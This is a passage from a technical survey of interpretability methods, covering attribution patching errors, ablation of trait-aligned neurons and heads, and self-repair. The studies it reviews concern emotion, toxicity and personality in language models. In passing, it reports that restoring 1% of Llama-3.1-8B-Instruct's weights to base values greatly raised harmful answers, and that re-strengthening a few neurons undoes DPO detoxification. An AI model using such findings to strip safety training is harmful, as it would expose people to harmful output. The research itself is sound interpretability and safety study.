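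They also point out that some metrics have no usable gradient. One example is the commonly used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its normal ones. It is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every component. The squared change in a probe score would have the same problem, but the plain probe score avoids it.

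### Saturated attention

An attention head computes its attention weights with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full swap may move the head's attention to other tokens.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is 0.998. If a swap lowers its score by 8, the weight falls by 0.88 to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. If the swap is reversed, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.84, close to the real rise of 0.88.

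Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B, apparently for this reason. A head decides where to attend by comparing the query at the current token with the key at each earlier token. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after a query or key swap, then uses the gradient for everything that follows. In the example above, this would recover the full fall of 0.88. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

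This correction does not help with every saturated head. Trait studies usually swap a head's averaged values, r_i, rather than its query or key. If r_i matters because it changes where a later head attends, the estimate still relies on the gradient through that later head's softmax.

### Effects that cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly raises the probe score by 10 but causes later components to lower it by 8, for a total effect of 2. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by a quarter, the estimated total effect is 10 − 10 = 0, and the head drops out of the ranking.

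To deal with this cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer (32 times for a 32-layer model), each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer's output. Blocking the layer responsible for the cancellation makes the component's score large again. AtP* then averages the absolute values of these estimates. For a trait, keeping the separate estimates and their signs would be better.

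With a probe score, comparing a component's direct and indirect parts can reveal this kind of cancellation, but not always. Kramár and colleagues highlight three MLP neurons whose estimates improved greatly. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, but the third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

### Correcting for curvature

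Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the path. If δ is the change in the component's activation and g is the gradient, the corrected estimate is

estimated effect = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. For example, suppose the metric is the square of a single activation, and a swap moves the activation from 1 to 2. The gradient is 2, so the first estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction adds 1, which gives the exact answer of 3. The Hessian is too large to compute in full for a real model, but a second backward pass gives its product with δ, which is all the formula needs.

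The correction fails in the toy model because N's response is linear on either side of its threshold, so the second derivative is zero at both ends and head A's estimate remains −6. Most current language models use smooth activation functions, which makes this less of a problem, but a large swap can still move an activation well beyond the region that the second derivative describes. Splitting the swap into several smaller steps and correcting each one helps, and the remaining error should shrink with the square of the number of steps.

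The table shows median errors as a percentage of the exact effect.

| Component | Model | Gradient only | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
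| Neurons before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Whole MLP outputs | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The gradient alone is usually accurate for single heads and for neurons after the activation function. It is much less accurate for whole MLP outputs, which fits Nanda's advice to use it for small pieces of the network.

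Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in the gradient estimate comes from the network's response to a swap, not from the component's own non-linearity. In three model families, the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using the local curvature as a correction gave errors above 750%.

Their explanation is clearly right for heads, whose outputs simply add to the residual stream. It is less convincing for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the error was 35% before the neuron's activation function and 4% after it, with nothing else between those two points. The local correction also left out how strongly the metric depends on each neuron's output, so a weak correlation is unsurprising even if the activation function causes much of the error.

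Errors were often larger for the heads with the largest effects. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the top five heads as a share of the range of exact effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error on the Mary-and-John task was 20%, and it fell to 8% with the correction and 4% with five steps. On factual questions, it was 53% and fell only to 49%. In Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error on the Mary-and-John task from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

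The integrated gradients estimate for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points increases. But in Pythia-410M, the error on the Mary-and-John task was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, so having too few points is unlikely to explain all of the remaining error. The estimates and the exact swaps may have measured slightly different things.

Applying the correction to one head at a time takes a forward pass and two backward passes per head, which is more computation than an exact swap. Zhang and Wang describe a version that handles all the components together and takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. But this version multiplies the full Hessian by all the changes at once, so the result includes interactions between components and does not isolate the correction for a single swap. The correction is worth using only if it takes less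 computation than patching and is sufficiently free of these interactions.

### A score for doubtful estimates

The second-order term can also show which estimates to distrust. The reliability score divides its size by the size of the first estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · g|

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the example with the squared activation, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

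For example, the correction improved the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. The head's exact effect was 0.77, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.40 and its rank to 12th.

In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the heads and neurons with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. The same cutoff flagged 40% of components in this test and 7% in another test of the same model, so the right value depends on the task and components. Excluding the quarter of components with the smallest effects made the score much more accurate.

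### Correcting estimates with a few exact swaps

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many neurons' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They therefore used exact patching on 256 neurons per layer, combining a representative sample with the neurons that had the largest estimates. They then shifted all the other estimates by the representative sample's median error.

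In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact swaps of the neurons with the largest estimates. In two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reduction was 11 to 24%. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, so the correction adds little if you only need a shortlist.

The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from only the neurons with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine tests.

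Averaging over many prompts does not necessarily remove these errors, because the estimate for a given component tends to be wrong in the same direction each time. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, learning each head's usual error from a few prompts and correcting for it reduced the error in the head's estimated average effect on factual questions by 75 to 79%. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction procedure increased the error by 52%. A correction learned on one set of contrast pairs therefore needs testing on others.

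### Comparing gradients with learned masks

The methods so far estimate the effect of one swap at a time. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whole sets of components. It keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest with their activations from a contrasting prompt, and measures what fraction of the model's logit difference remains. The main score averages this fraction over sets of different sizes. A fraction of 1 means the set reproduces the full model's logit difference.

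*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking of components directly. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its normal activation with its activation from the contrasting prompt. At each training step, the method randomly chooses how many components to keep and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. The first step gives scores closely related to integrated gradients. Further training can then adjust the ranking to reflect how components work together.

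The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the learned masks did, but ranked whole MLP layers differently. Exact swaps gave rankings close to those from the masks. This suggests that a simple gradient is more likely to give a wrong estimate for an MLP layer than for a head, which fits the errors for Qwen in the table above.

**Individual neurons.** Arora and colleagues also ranked individual neurons at each token in Llama-3.1-8B. The learned masks scored highest on the main measure for every kind of component, including neurons. On a second measure, which is higher when a small set of components still gives the right answer, integrated gradients scored close to the masks and sometimes higher. A researcher who wants a short list of neurons may therefore get most of the benefit from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the path, without training a mask.

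A method can score highly on this benchmark without recovering the model's usual computation. Learned edge masks scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, while the next best method scored 1.95. The chosen edges therefore favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model did. This can happen if a method leaves out components that normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. If the same method were used to rank components for sycophancy, it could omit the heads that usually reduce sycophancy.

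Masks have an important advantage for traits because they can use a judge's rating as the metric. In a separate experiment on weights, Arora and colleagues trained a mask to find the changes that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the model's weights to their values in the base model raised its score for harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on a maths test fell only slightly, from 81.0 to 79.5. Using gradients to choose the weights, with the same training objective, raised the harmful-answer score to 59.5 but greatly reduced the model's ability to follow instructions.

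### When part of a state has a larger effect than the whole

Training can also exaggerate the effect of a direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* studies methods that learn which part of a state to copy from one run to another. To first order, the effects of copying each perpendicular part of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

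The toy model's final state is (2, 3.5) on the trait run and (0, 0) on the neutral run. Copying the whole state into the neutral run raises the probe score by 3.5. Copying only the part along the direction (0.26, 0.97) raises it by 3.77, and copying the rest lowers it by 0.27. This direction has a larger effect because it includes some of the cue, even though it matches the trait less accurately than w does.

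On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of copying the whole state. Training the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. If a learned trait direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state at the same place, one should therefore check the training objective before treating the larger effect as better evidence.

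The effects add up exactly if the probe score is read at the layer of the swap. If later layers respond to the swap before the score is read, the effects add up only approximately, for the same reason that attribution patching is approximate.

### Do these results apply to probe scores?

The error measurements above are for output metrics, mainly logit differences and log-probabilities. A probe score at layer L should be easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the later layers, the final normalisation or the conversion of logits into probabilities. Zhang and Wang's results support part of this argument. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, measured before the activation function, the error was 41% for log-probabilities, 39% for logit differences and 33% for a single raw logit.

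The number of layers between a component and the probe should also matter, but the evidence that fewer layers give a smoother response is mixed. In GPT-2 Small, curvature changed much less along the path for heads in later layers, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

Contrast pairs for traits may also produce larger errors than the tests described here, many of which changed a single token or swapped two names. An "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one can differ in every sentence, which may move the activations much further. Even in the toy model, where the metric is a probe score and only one neuron lies between head A and that score, the estimate is off by a factor of two.

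### Screening, flagging and checking

For attention heads, the simplest solution is often to skip the estimate. At 50 runs per second, patching 1,024 heads exactly takes about 20 seconds for one contrast pair and 70 minutes for 200 pairs. The gradient is more useful for neurons, or for heads at many separate tokens. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Estimate every component's effect in both directions, with one backward pass from the trait run and one from the neutral run. If the probe score changes in a straight line, the two estimates are equal and opposite.
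2. Flag components whose two estimates disagree, as head A's do (−6 and 0). Also flag those whose direct and indirect parts nearly cancel, and those whose activations change a lot but whose gradients are close to zero in both runs.
3. If there are too many flagged components to patch, average the gradient over about ten points between the two runs, moving all the components together. Use the result to decide which ones to patch first.
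4. Patch the flagged components and those with the largest positive and negative estimates exactly.
5. Patch a random sample of the remaining components exactly. If none of 300 has an effect above the chosen threshold, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest do.

Even 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,600, which is a lot to patch one at a time. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of the components the gradient estimate ranked low, so each run tests many at once. A large effect shows that the estimate missed something, and one can split the group to find it. A small effect is weaker evidence, because the effects of components in the same group may cancel.

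## Ablating the neurons aligned with a trait vector

Each neuron has one fixed output vector, so researchers can identify from the model's weights alone which neurons could push the residual stream along a trait vector. They can then remove those neurons and see whether the trait weakens. Researchers have tried versions of this for emotion, toxicity and personality, and the results depend heavily on how they chose the neurons and what they measured afterwards.

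### Alignment and contribution

A neuron's alignment with a trait is the dot product of its output vector with the trait vector. Its contribution is the alignment multiplied by its activation:

alignment of neuron j = w · v_j

contribution of neuron j = a_j (w · v_j)

Multiplying w by the transpose of W_down gives the alignment of every neuron in a layer without running the model. A neuron's contribution is its entry in the projection map, and computing it requires running the model. As with heads, one should also subtract the contribution on neutral prompts, and the four neurons below show why.

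| Neuron | Alignment | Activation, trait prompt | Activation, neutral prompt | Contribution, trait prompt | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| S | −1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

P has the highest alignment but is barely active, so it writes very little. R contributes the most on the trait prompt, but it contributes just as much on the neutral one. The largest change comes from S, which writes against the trait on the neutral prompt and stops on the trait prompt. S is already at zero during the trait run, so removing it would not reveal its effect. Swapping in its neutral activation would lower the probe score by 1.5.

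In gated MLPs, activations can also be negative, so a neuron whose output vector points away from the trait vector may still write towards it. Ranking neurons by alignment alone would put this neuron at the bottom.

### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some reference prompts. Zeroing R lowers the probe score on the trait prompt by 3, although R is unrelated to the trait. Setting R to 6, its average on neutral prompts, correctly leaves the score unchanged. For Q, both methods lower the score by 1.2 because Q's average on neutral prompts is 0.

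The drop in score also depends on the reference prompts. If they were an even mix of trait and neutral prompts, Q's average would be 2 and the score would fall by only 0.6. Averaging over neutral prompts is therefore the better default for a trait.

Mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages, can do more damage than zeroing them, even though it keeps them closer to their usual values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in Llama-3.2-3B, on coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. Zeroing raised perplexity by 4.6 to 5.8 from a baseline of 7.0, while mean ablation raised it by 7.4 to 8.8. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) used zero ablation throughout because the effects of mean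 ablation varied so much between the reward models it studied. Both methods are worth running, and a result that appears under only one should be treated with caution.

### Sweeps and random controls

Removing one neuron rarely changes much, so most studies remove the top two neurons in each layer, then the top four, and so on, and plot the strength of the trait against the number removed. A steep fall that quickly levels off suggests that a few neurons account for most of the effect. If the trait keeps weakening as more neurons are removed, many neurons probably contribute to it.

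The usual control removes the same number of neurons at random. This is a weak test because many neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so removing them changes almost nothing. A better control removes, for each chosen neuron, another from the same layer that writes a vector of similar length, |a_j| × ‖v_j‖, but with little alignment to w. For mean ablation, the length to match is that of the change, |a_j − average| × ‖v_j‖. Matching on activation alone is not enough because output vectors also differ in length.

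If the metric is the probe score, ablating matched control neurons will almost always change it less than ablating the aligned neurons, because the control neurons write in other directions. Matching is most useful when the metric is the text the model generates, because it then shows whether the trait weakened because the ablation removed what the aligned neurons wrote or because it disturbed the model.

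### Emotion circuits in Llama-3.2-3B

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, the most detailed study of this kind, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the components behind six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday scenarios, such as sending a weekly report to a manager. Each scenario had a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, which gave 480 event descriptions without explicit emotion words. They made a second set of the same size in the same way for testing.

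The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. A system prompt instructed it to "Always reply in anger", or in one of the other emotions. It did so for 99% of the test events, according to ratings by GPT-4o-mini that the team checked by hand.

Wang and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions to remove what the six runs had in common. They then averaged over events to get a vector for each emotion after every attention and MLP layer. Adding these vectors in layers 11 to 20, without any emotion instruction, produced the intended emotion in 91% of test replies. The rate was lowest for surprise, at 68%.

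Since the system prompt names the emotion, the vectors may partly represent the word "anger" or the instruction to sound angry. The emotions were already perfectly separable after the first layer, where the model can have computed little about how an angry reply would sound. But steering with the vectors worked, which shows that they do more than encode the instruction.

For each emotion and layer, the team ranked neurons by their average contribution to that layer's emotion vector. They did not subtract the neurons' contribution under the other emotions, so a neuron like R could rank highly. They then zeroed the top neurons at the last token and measured the residual stream's projection onto the emotion vector, summed over all layers.

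Removing two neurons per layer sharply reduced the projection, and removing four caused another sharp drop. The projection then quickly levelled off, changing little up to 128 per layer. Two per layer is 56 neurons in the whole model, and 128 per layer is about 1.6% of the model's neurons. Removing random neurons had almost no effect.

To rank heads, they zeroed one at a time and measured the projection just after the same attention layer. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the change is exactly minus the head's entry in a projection map. The ranking therefore measures direct effects, even though it comes from an intervention. As with the neurons, removing the top heads in every layer gave a curve that fell steeply and then levelled off before eight heads per layer.

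**Adding the emotion.** They then removed the emotion instruction and pushed the chosen components towards the emotion. Each neuron received its average activation for that emotion minus its average over all six emotions, and each head received the equivalent difference vector. The projection rose steeply with the first few components and again levelled off.

Finally, Wang and colleagues combined the neurons and heads into one circuit per emotion. Each circuit had 560 components, an average of ten per attention or MLP layer. They gave every layer a minimum number of components and assigned the rest to layers where a small push had the largest effect on the final residual stream. Pushing the circuit's components produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test replies. The success rate was lowest for anger, at about 98%, and reached 100% for surprise.

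The circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads. Much of the head overlap could be due to chance, because Llama-3.2-3B has only 24 heads per layer. If each circuit used ten heads per layer, two random choices would share about four, which is 42% of each set or 26% of the two sets combined. Two random choices of ten neurons from 8,192 would share almost none. Any comparison of attention with MLPs based on these overlaps has to allow for this difference in chance overlap.

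### How much of the fall is built in

Wang and colleagues chose neurons because they write along the emotion vector, then measured the residual stream's projection onto the same vector. Zeroing a neuron that contributes 2 to its layer's projection lowers that projection by 2, whatever the neuron's role in the emotion. Only the responses of later layers or differences between the two sets of events could have produced a different result.

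Summing the projections over layers also inflates the fall. Suppose the emotion direction is the same in every layer and the chosen neurons write 1 unit along it in each of the 28 layers. The first layer's unit stays in the residual stream and is counted 28 times, the second layer's is counted 27 times, and so on. Removing all of them lowers the summed score by 406, although the projection of the final residual stream falls by only 28. The real directions change between early and late layers, so the effect will be smaller, but contributions from early neurons are still counted more times than those from late ones.

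The selection rule doesn't guarantee a plateau, because ablating each further neuron with a positive contribution should lower the projection a little more. A flat curve therefore means either that the remaining contributions are tiny or that self-repair in later layers compensates for the ablation. The curve measures the projection onto the direction, not the emotion of the reply.

The same experiments in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how much the results depend on the model and the control. The table gives the change in the summed projection, averaged over the six emotions.

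| Removed per layer | Chosen neurons | Random neurons | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | not tested | −107 | −129 |
| 2 | −143 | −0.3 | −201 | −171 |
| 4 | −214 | −0.4 | −312 | −210 |
| 8 | −298 | −0.8 | −512 | −323 |
| 128 | −632 | −10 | not tested | not tested |
| 512 | −807 | −42 | not tested | not tested |

In Qwen, the effect does not plateau as more neurons are ablated. Ablating the first four per layer produces only about a quarter of the fall seen at 512, so Qwen seems to spread the writing over many more neurons. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the two models as showing the same pattern.

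Removing random heads lowered the projection nearly as much as removing the chosen ones, and with one head removed per layer, the random heads lowered it more. Random heads are a more demanding control than random neurons because they usually write something substantial, and the chosen heads barely pass it. The chosen heads did better when the team added the emotion instead of removing it. Pushing eight of them per layer raised the projection by 165 on average, compared with 22 for random heads.

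### What the written replies add

The 99.65% result avoids both problems because it comes from judging the model's replies, not from the projection. The model was replying to new events, with no emotion instruction in the prompt. This is good evidence that pushing on these components is enough to make the model sound angry or surprised.

The result is weaker evidence that the model has an emotion circuit of this shape. Adding fixed amounts to a fixed set of neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, the sum of the neurons' output vectors weighted by those amounts. The same is true for heads. The method is therefore a form of steering that adds a different vector after every attention and MLP layer, and the comparison with ordinary steering (91%) compares two steering methods that differ in strength and location. Replies were not tested with 560 random or matched components, and fluency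 was not tested.

Qwen was also much harder to control. At twice the strength, its circuits produced the intended emotion in 66% of replies, ranging from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. Ordinary steering produced it in about 33%, and asking for the emotion in about 92%. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen less likely to express negative emotions, but that would not explain the 100% rate for disgust.

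The missing experiment is to leave the emotion instruction in place, remove the chosen neurons and have a judge read the replies. This would show whether the model normally needs these neurons to sound angry. Izawa and colleagues did this for persona heads. Here, the claim that the components are necessary currently rests on the projection alone.

### Neurons that fire for an emotion

Another way to find emotion neurons is to look at when they activate, regardless of what they write. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used nearly 300,000 synthetic dialogues, each expressing one of the same six emotions. They counted how often each neuron was active for each emotion and kept the 1% whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions, measured by entropy. They then zeroed one emotion's neurons and asked the model to name the emotion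 in a dialogue.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96% to 37%. But removing the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happiness, and removing the anger neurons made the model slightly better at recognising anger. In the 70-billion-parameter version, removing the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93% to 74%, but removing the disgust neurons left accuracy on disgust almost unchanged.

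Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate when the ablation has no effect. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the selection rule can pick a neuron that is active only in angry dialogues but writes a vector that has no influence on the answer. Accuracy for a single emotion can also be misleading when the model must choose between six labels. If an ablation makes the model answer "anger" more often in general, accuracy on angry dialogues will rise even if the model has become worse at telling emotions apart.

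In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same selection rule to the same 8-billion-parameter model with a different set of dialogues. Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust, which had fallen dramatically in the earlier study. Zheng and colleagues also found activity concentrated in the last few layers, whereas Lee and colleagues found most of it in the middle layers. The list of emotion neurons therefore seems to depend a lot on the dataset.

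Zheng and colleagues also tried "mean masking", which raised accuracy for four emotions. This method replaces a neuron's activation with the average activation of the other neurons in the layer, so it differs from ordinary mean ablation, and the replacement may be far from the neuron's own usual value.

The study concludes that the standard methods are unreliable and proposes an "adaptive" one. This method selects a new set of neurons by how much their activation differs between the target emotion and the rest, then turns those neurons down. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, it adjusts the selection and turns them down further. Accuracy on separate test data then fell by 8 to 14 percentage points for every emotion. But this doesn't show that the chosen neurons were special, because the procedure keeps increasing the damage until accuracy falls, and the study didn't run the same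 procedure on matched random neurons for comparison.

Results are more consistent in models that take speech as input. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) report that deactivating an emotion's neurons in three such models harmed recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others. They compared several ways of choosing neurons, including one based on entropy, so selecting neurons by activity does not necessarily produce the mixed results seen in text models.

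These three studies test whether a model recognises an emotion in someone else's words. Wang and colleagues studied how a model expresses emotions, which may involve different neurons.

### Toxic output vectors

Research on toxicity has used the method closest to the selection rule at the start of this section. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 Medium to detect toxic comments, then looked for MLP output vectors with a high cosine similarity to the probe's weights. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

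They then trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The toxic output vectors barely changed, but their neurons became less active because training had shifted the residual stream that they read. The model kept the ability to write toxic text, and strengthening the input weights of a few of these neurons made it toxic again.

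*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2025) found that lower activations in the toxic neurons explain between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model, in tests on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small changes across the MLP neurons as a whole, with some writing less along the toxicity direction and others writing more against it.

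A short list of the best-aligned neurons misses nearly all of these changes. It leaves out neurons that write against toxicity, like S in the example, because their alignment is negative. It also leaves out weakly aligned neurons. Each of these can make only a small difference, but thousands of them together can outweigh a few dozen strongly aligned neurons. So an ablation can correctly show that the top neurons promote toxic words and still leave most of the effect of training unexplained.

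### Personality neurons

Two studies of personality chose neurons by how much their activity changes between opposite traits. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer open-ended questions as, for example, an extravert and an introvert. They used about 36,000 questions for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A neuron counted as an extravert neuron if the share of generated tokens on which it was active was at least 10 percentage points higher in the extraverted answers than in the introverted ones, and as an introvert neuron if the difference went the other way.

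In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method selected around 20,000 neurons per trait. To make the model more extraverted, it increases the activations of the extravert neurons and caps those of the introvert neurons at zero. Deng and colleagues report that this works about as well as fine-tuning. Because the method makes both changes at once, its success doesn't show what removing either group would do.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, suspected that most of these neurons had little to do with personality. Using 1,000 contrast pairs per trait, they kept a neuron only if its average activation differed by more than about 0.8 standard deviations between the high and low versions of the trait, and the raw difference was among the largest in the model. About 700 neurons met both criteria for each end of a trait.

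The table compares the two methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over the five traits. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 for the trait and for fluency. The last two rows give the change, in percentage points, on a maths test and a trivia test when the method pushed the trait up or down.

| | Deng and colleagues | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for each end of a trait | about 21,700 | about 710 |
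| Trait rating | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Fluency | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Maths, trait up / down | −16.0 / −40.8 | −10.3 / −5.1 |
| Trivia, trait up / down | −5.1 / −6.5 | −6.2 / −8.2 |

DPN-LE used about 3% as many neurons as the older method, came close to it on the trait rating, and did much less damage to maths. The older method did the most damage when it made the model less open, which cut maths accuracy by 66 points, from 75% to about 9%. But DPN-LE's answers were less fluent and it was slightly worse at trivia, so using fewer neurons did not reduce every side effect. The two methods also adjust neurons by different amounts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from which neurons they select.

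Neither rule uses the neurons' output vectors, so a neuron could pass both DPN-LE tests even if its output vector is orthogonal to every direction that matters for personality. An easy check would be to multiply each neuron's activation difference by its alignment with a trait vector. The last column of the table of P, Q, R and S shows this product.

### Neurons that serve several purposes

The losses in maths suggest that personality neurons are also used for other tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova studied this kind of sharing in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. They trained GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, in three sizes each, to prefer helpful replies, harmless replies or both. For each kind of data, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same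 distribution over layers.

They then zeroed different groups of neurons in the model trained on both goals. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points on either type of task. The shared neurons are also the ones with high activations on both kinds of text, so removing them may simply disturb the model more. The larger drops are therefore only tentative evidence that both goals rely on the shared neurons.

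Swapping activations gave more specific evidence. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model and then from the harmless one. The two swaps tended to move performance on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions, while swapping random neurons tended to move it in the same direction. There was little difference on helpfulness tasks. The same neurons can therefore carry conflicting signals, at least for harmlessness, and zeroing the neurons removes both signals.

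Side effects can be almost as large as the intended effect. Haider and colleagues masked the 30% of residual-stream coordinates that were most active for one emotion, in the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell by 80 percentage points on that emotion, but also by 70 on the others. Someone who tested only the target emotion would have concluded that the coordinates were essential to it. Masking half of the coordinates in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task lowered accuracy by 74 points on the target emotion and 10 on the others.

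These masks are much larger than the sets of MLP neurons in most trait studies, so they probably overstate the damage that ablation usually does. Haider and colleagues tried to limit the damage by masking a coordinate only when its value fell within the range typical of the target emotion. In Llama, the target emotion suffered just as much, and the other emotions still lost 59 points. Perplexity rose from 7.0 to only 8.1, compared with 11.6 before the restriction. The restriction therefore removed most of the harm to ordinary text, but the emotions remained hard to separate.

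## Ablating heads, and why the rest of the network can compensate

A head may contribute a lot to a trait even if removing it barely changes the trait, because later components recompute after the removal and some may make up for what the head no longer writes. Adding one neuron to the toy model is enough to produce this effect.

### A backup neuron in the toy model

The new neuron, M, comes after neuron N and has the output vector (0, 1). Its activation is max(0, x1 − x2), so it is active only when the cue exceeds the trait. On the trait prompt, M reads (2, 3.5). Since x1 − x2 is −1.5, M writes nothing and the score stays at 3.5. M is also inactive on the neutral prompt.

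If we set N to zero, M's input becomes (2, 0.5). Its activation rises to 1.5, and the score is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. N's direct effect is 3, but zeroing it lowers the score by only 1.5. Zeroing M alone changes nothing. Zeroing both neurons lowers the score by 3, which is twice the total drop from zeroing each one separately.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

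self-repair = change in the metric − change in the component's direct effect

For N, this is −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5, which is what M writes. With a probe score, one can find the source of the repair by computing the projection map in both the normal and ablated runs. Subtracting the normal map from the ablated map gives −3 for N, +1.5 for M and 0 for everything else.

### Self-repair in language models

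"Interpretability in the Wild" first reported this behaviour, in the Mary-and-John circuit. Removing the heads that supported the right name caused backup heads to partly replace them and weakened the effect of the heads that normally opposed that name.

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a whole attention layer could cause another layer to compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. They were surprised to see this compensation even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next token.

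Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. In several model families, ablating many of the heads in later layers changed the logit less than their direct effect would suggest. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. A head's average effect can therefore be small because losses on some prompts offset gains on others.

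Some self-repair doesn't involve other heads or neurons at all. The model divides the final residual stream by a scale S before computing logits. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, which reduces the scale to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

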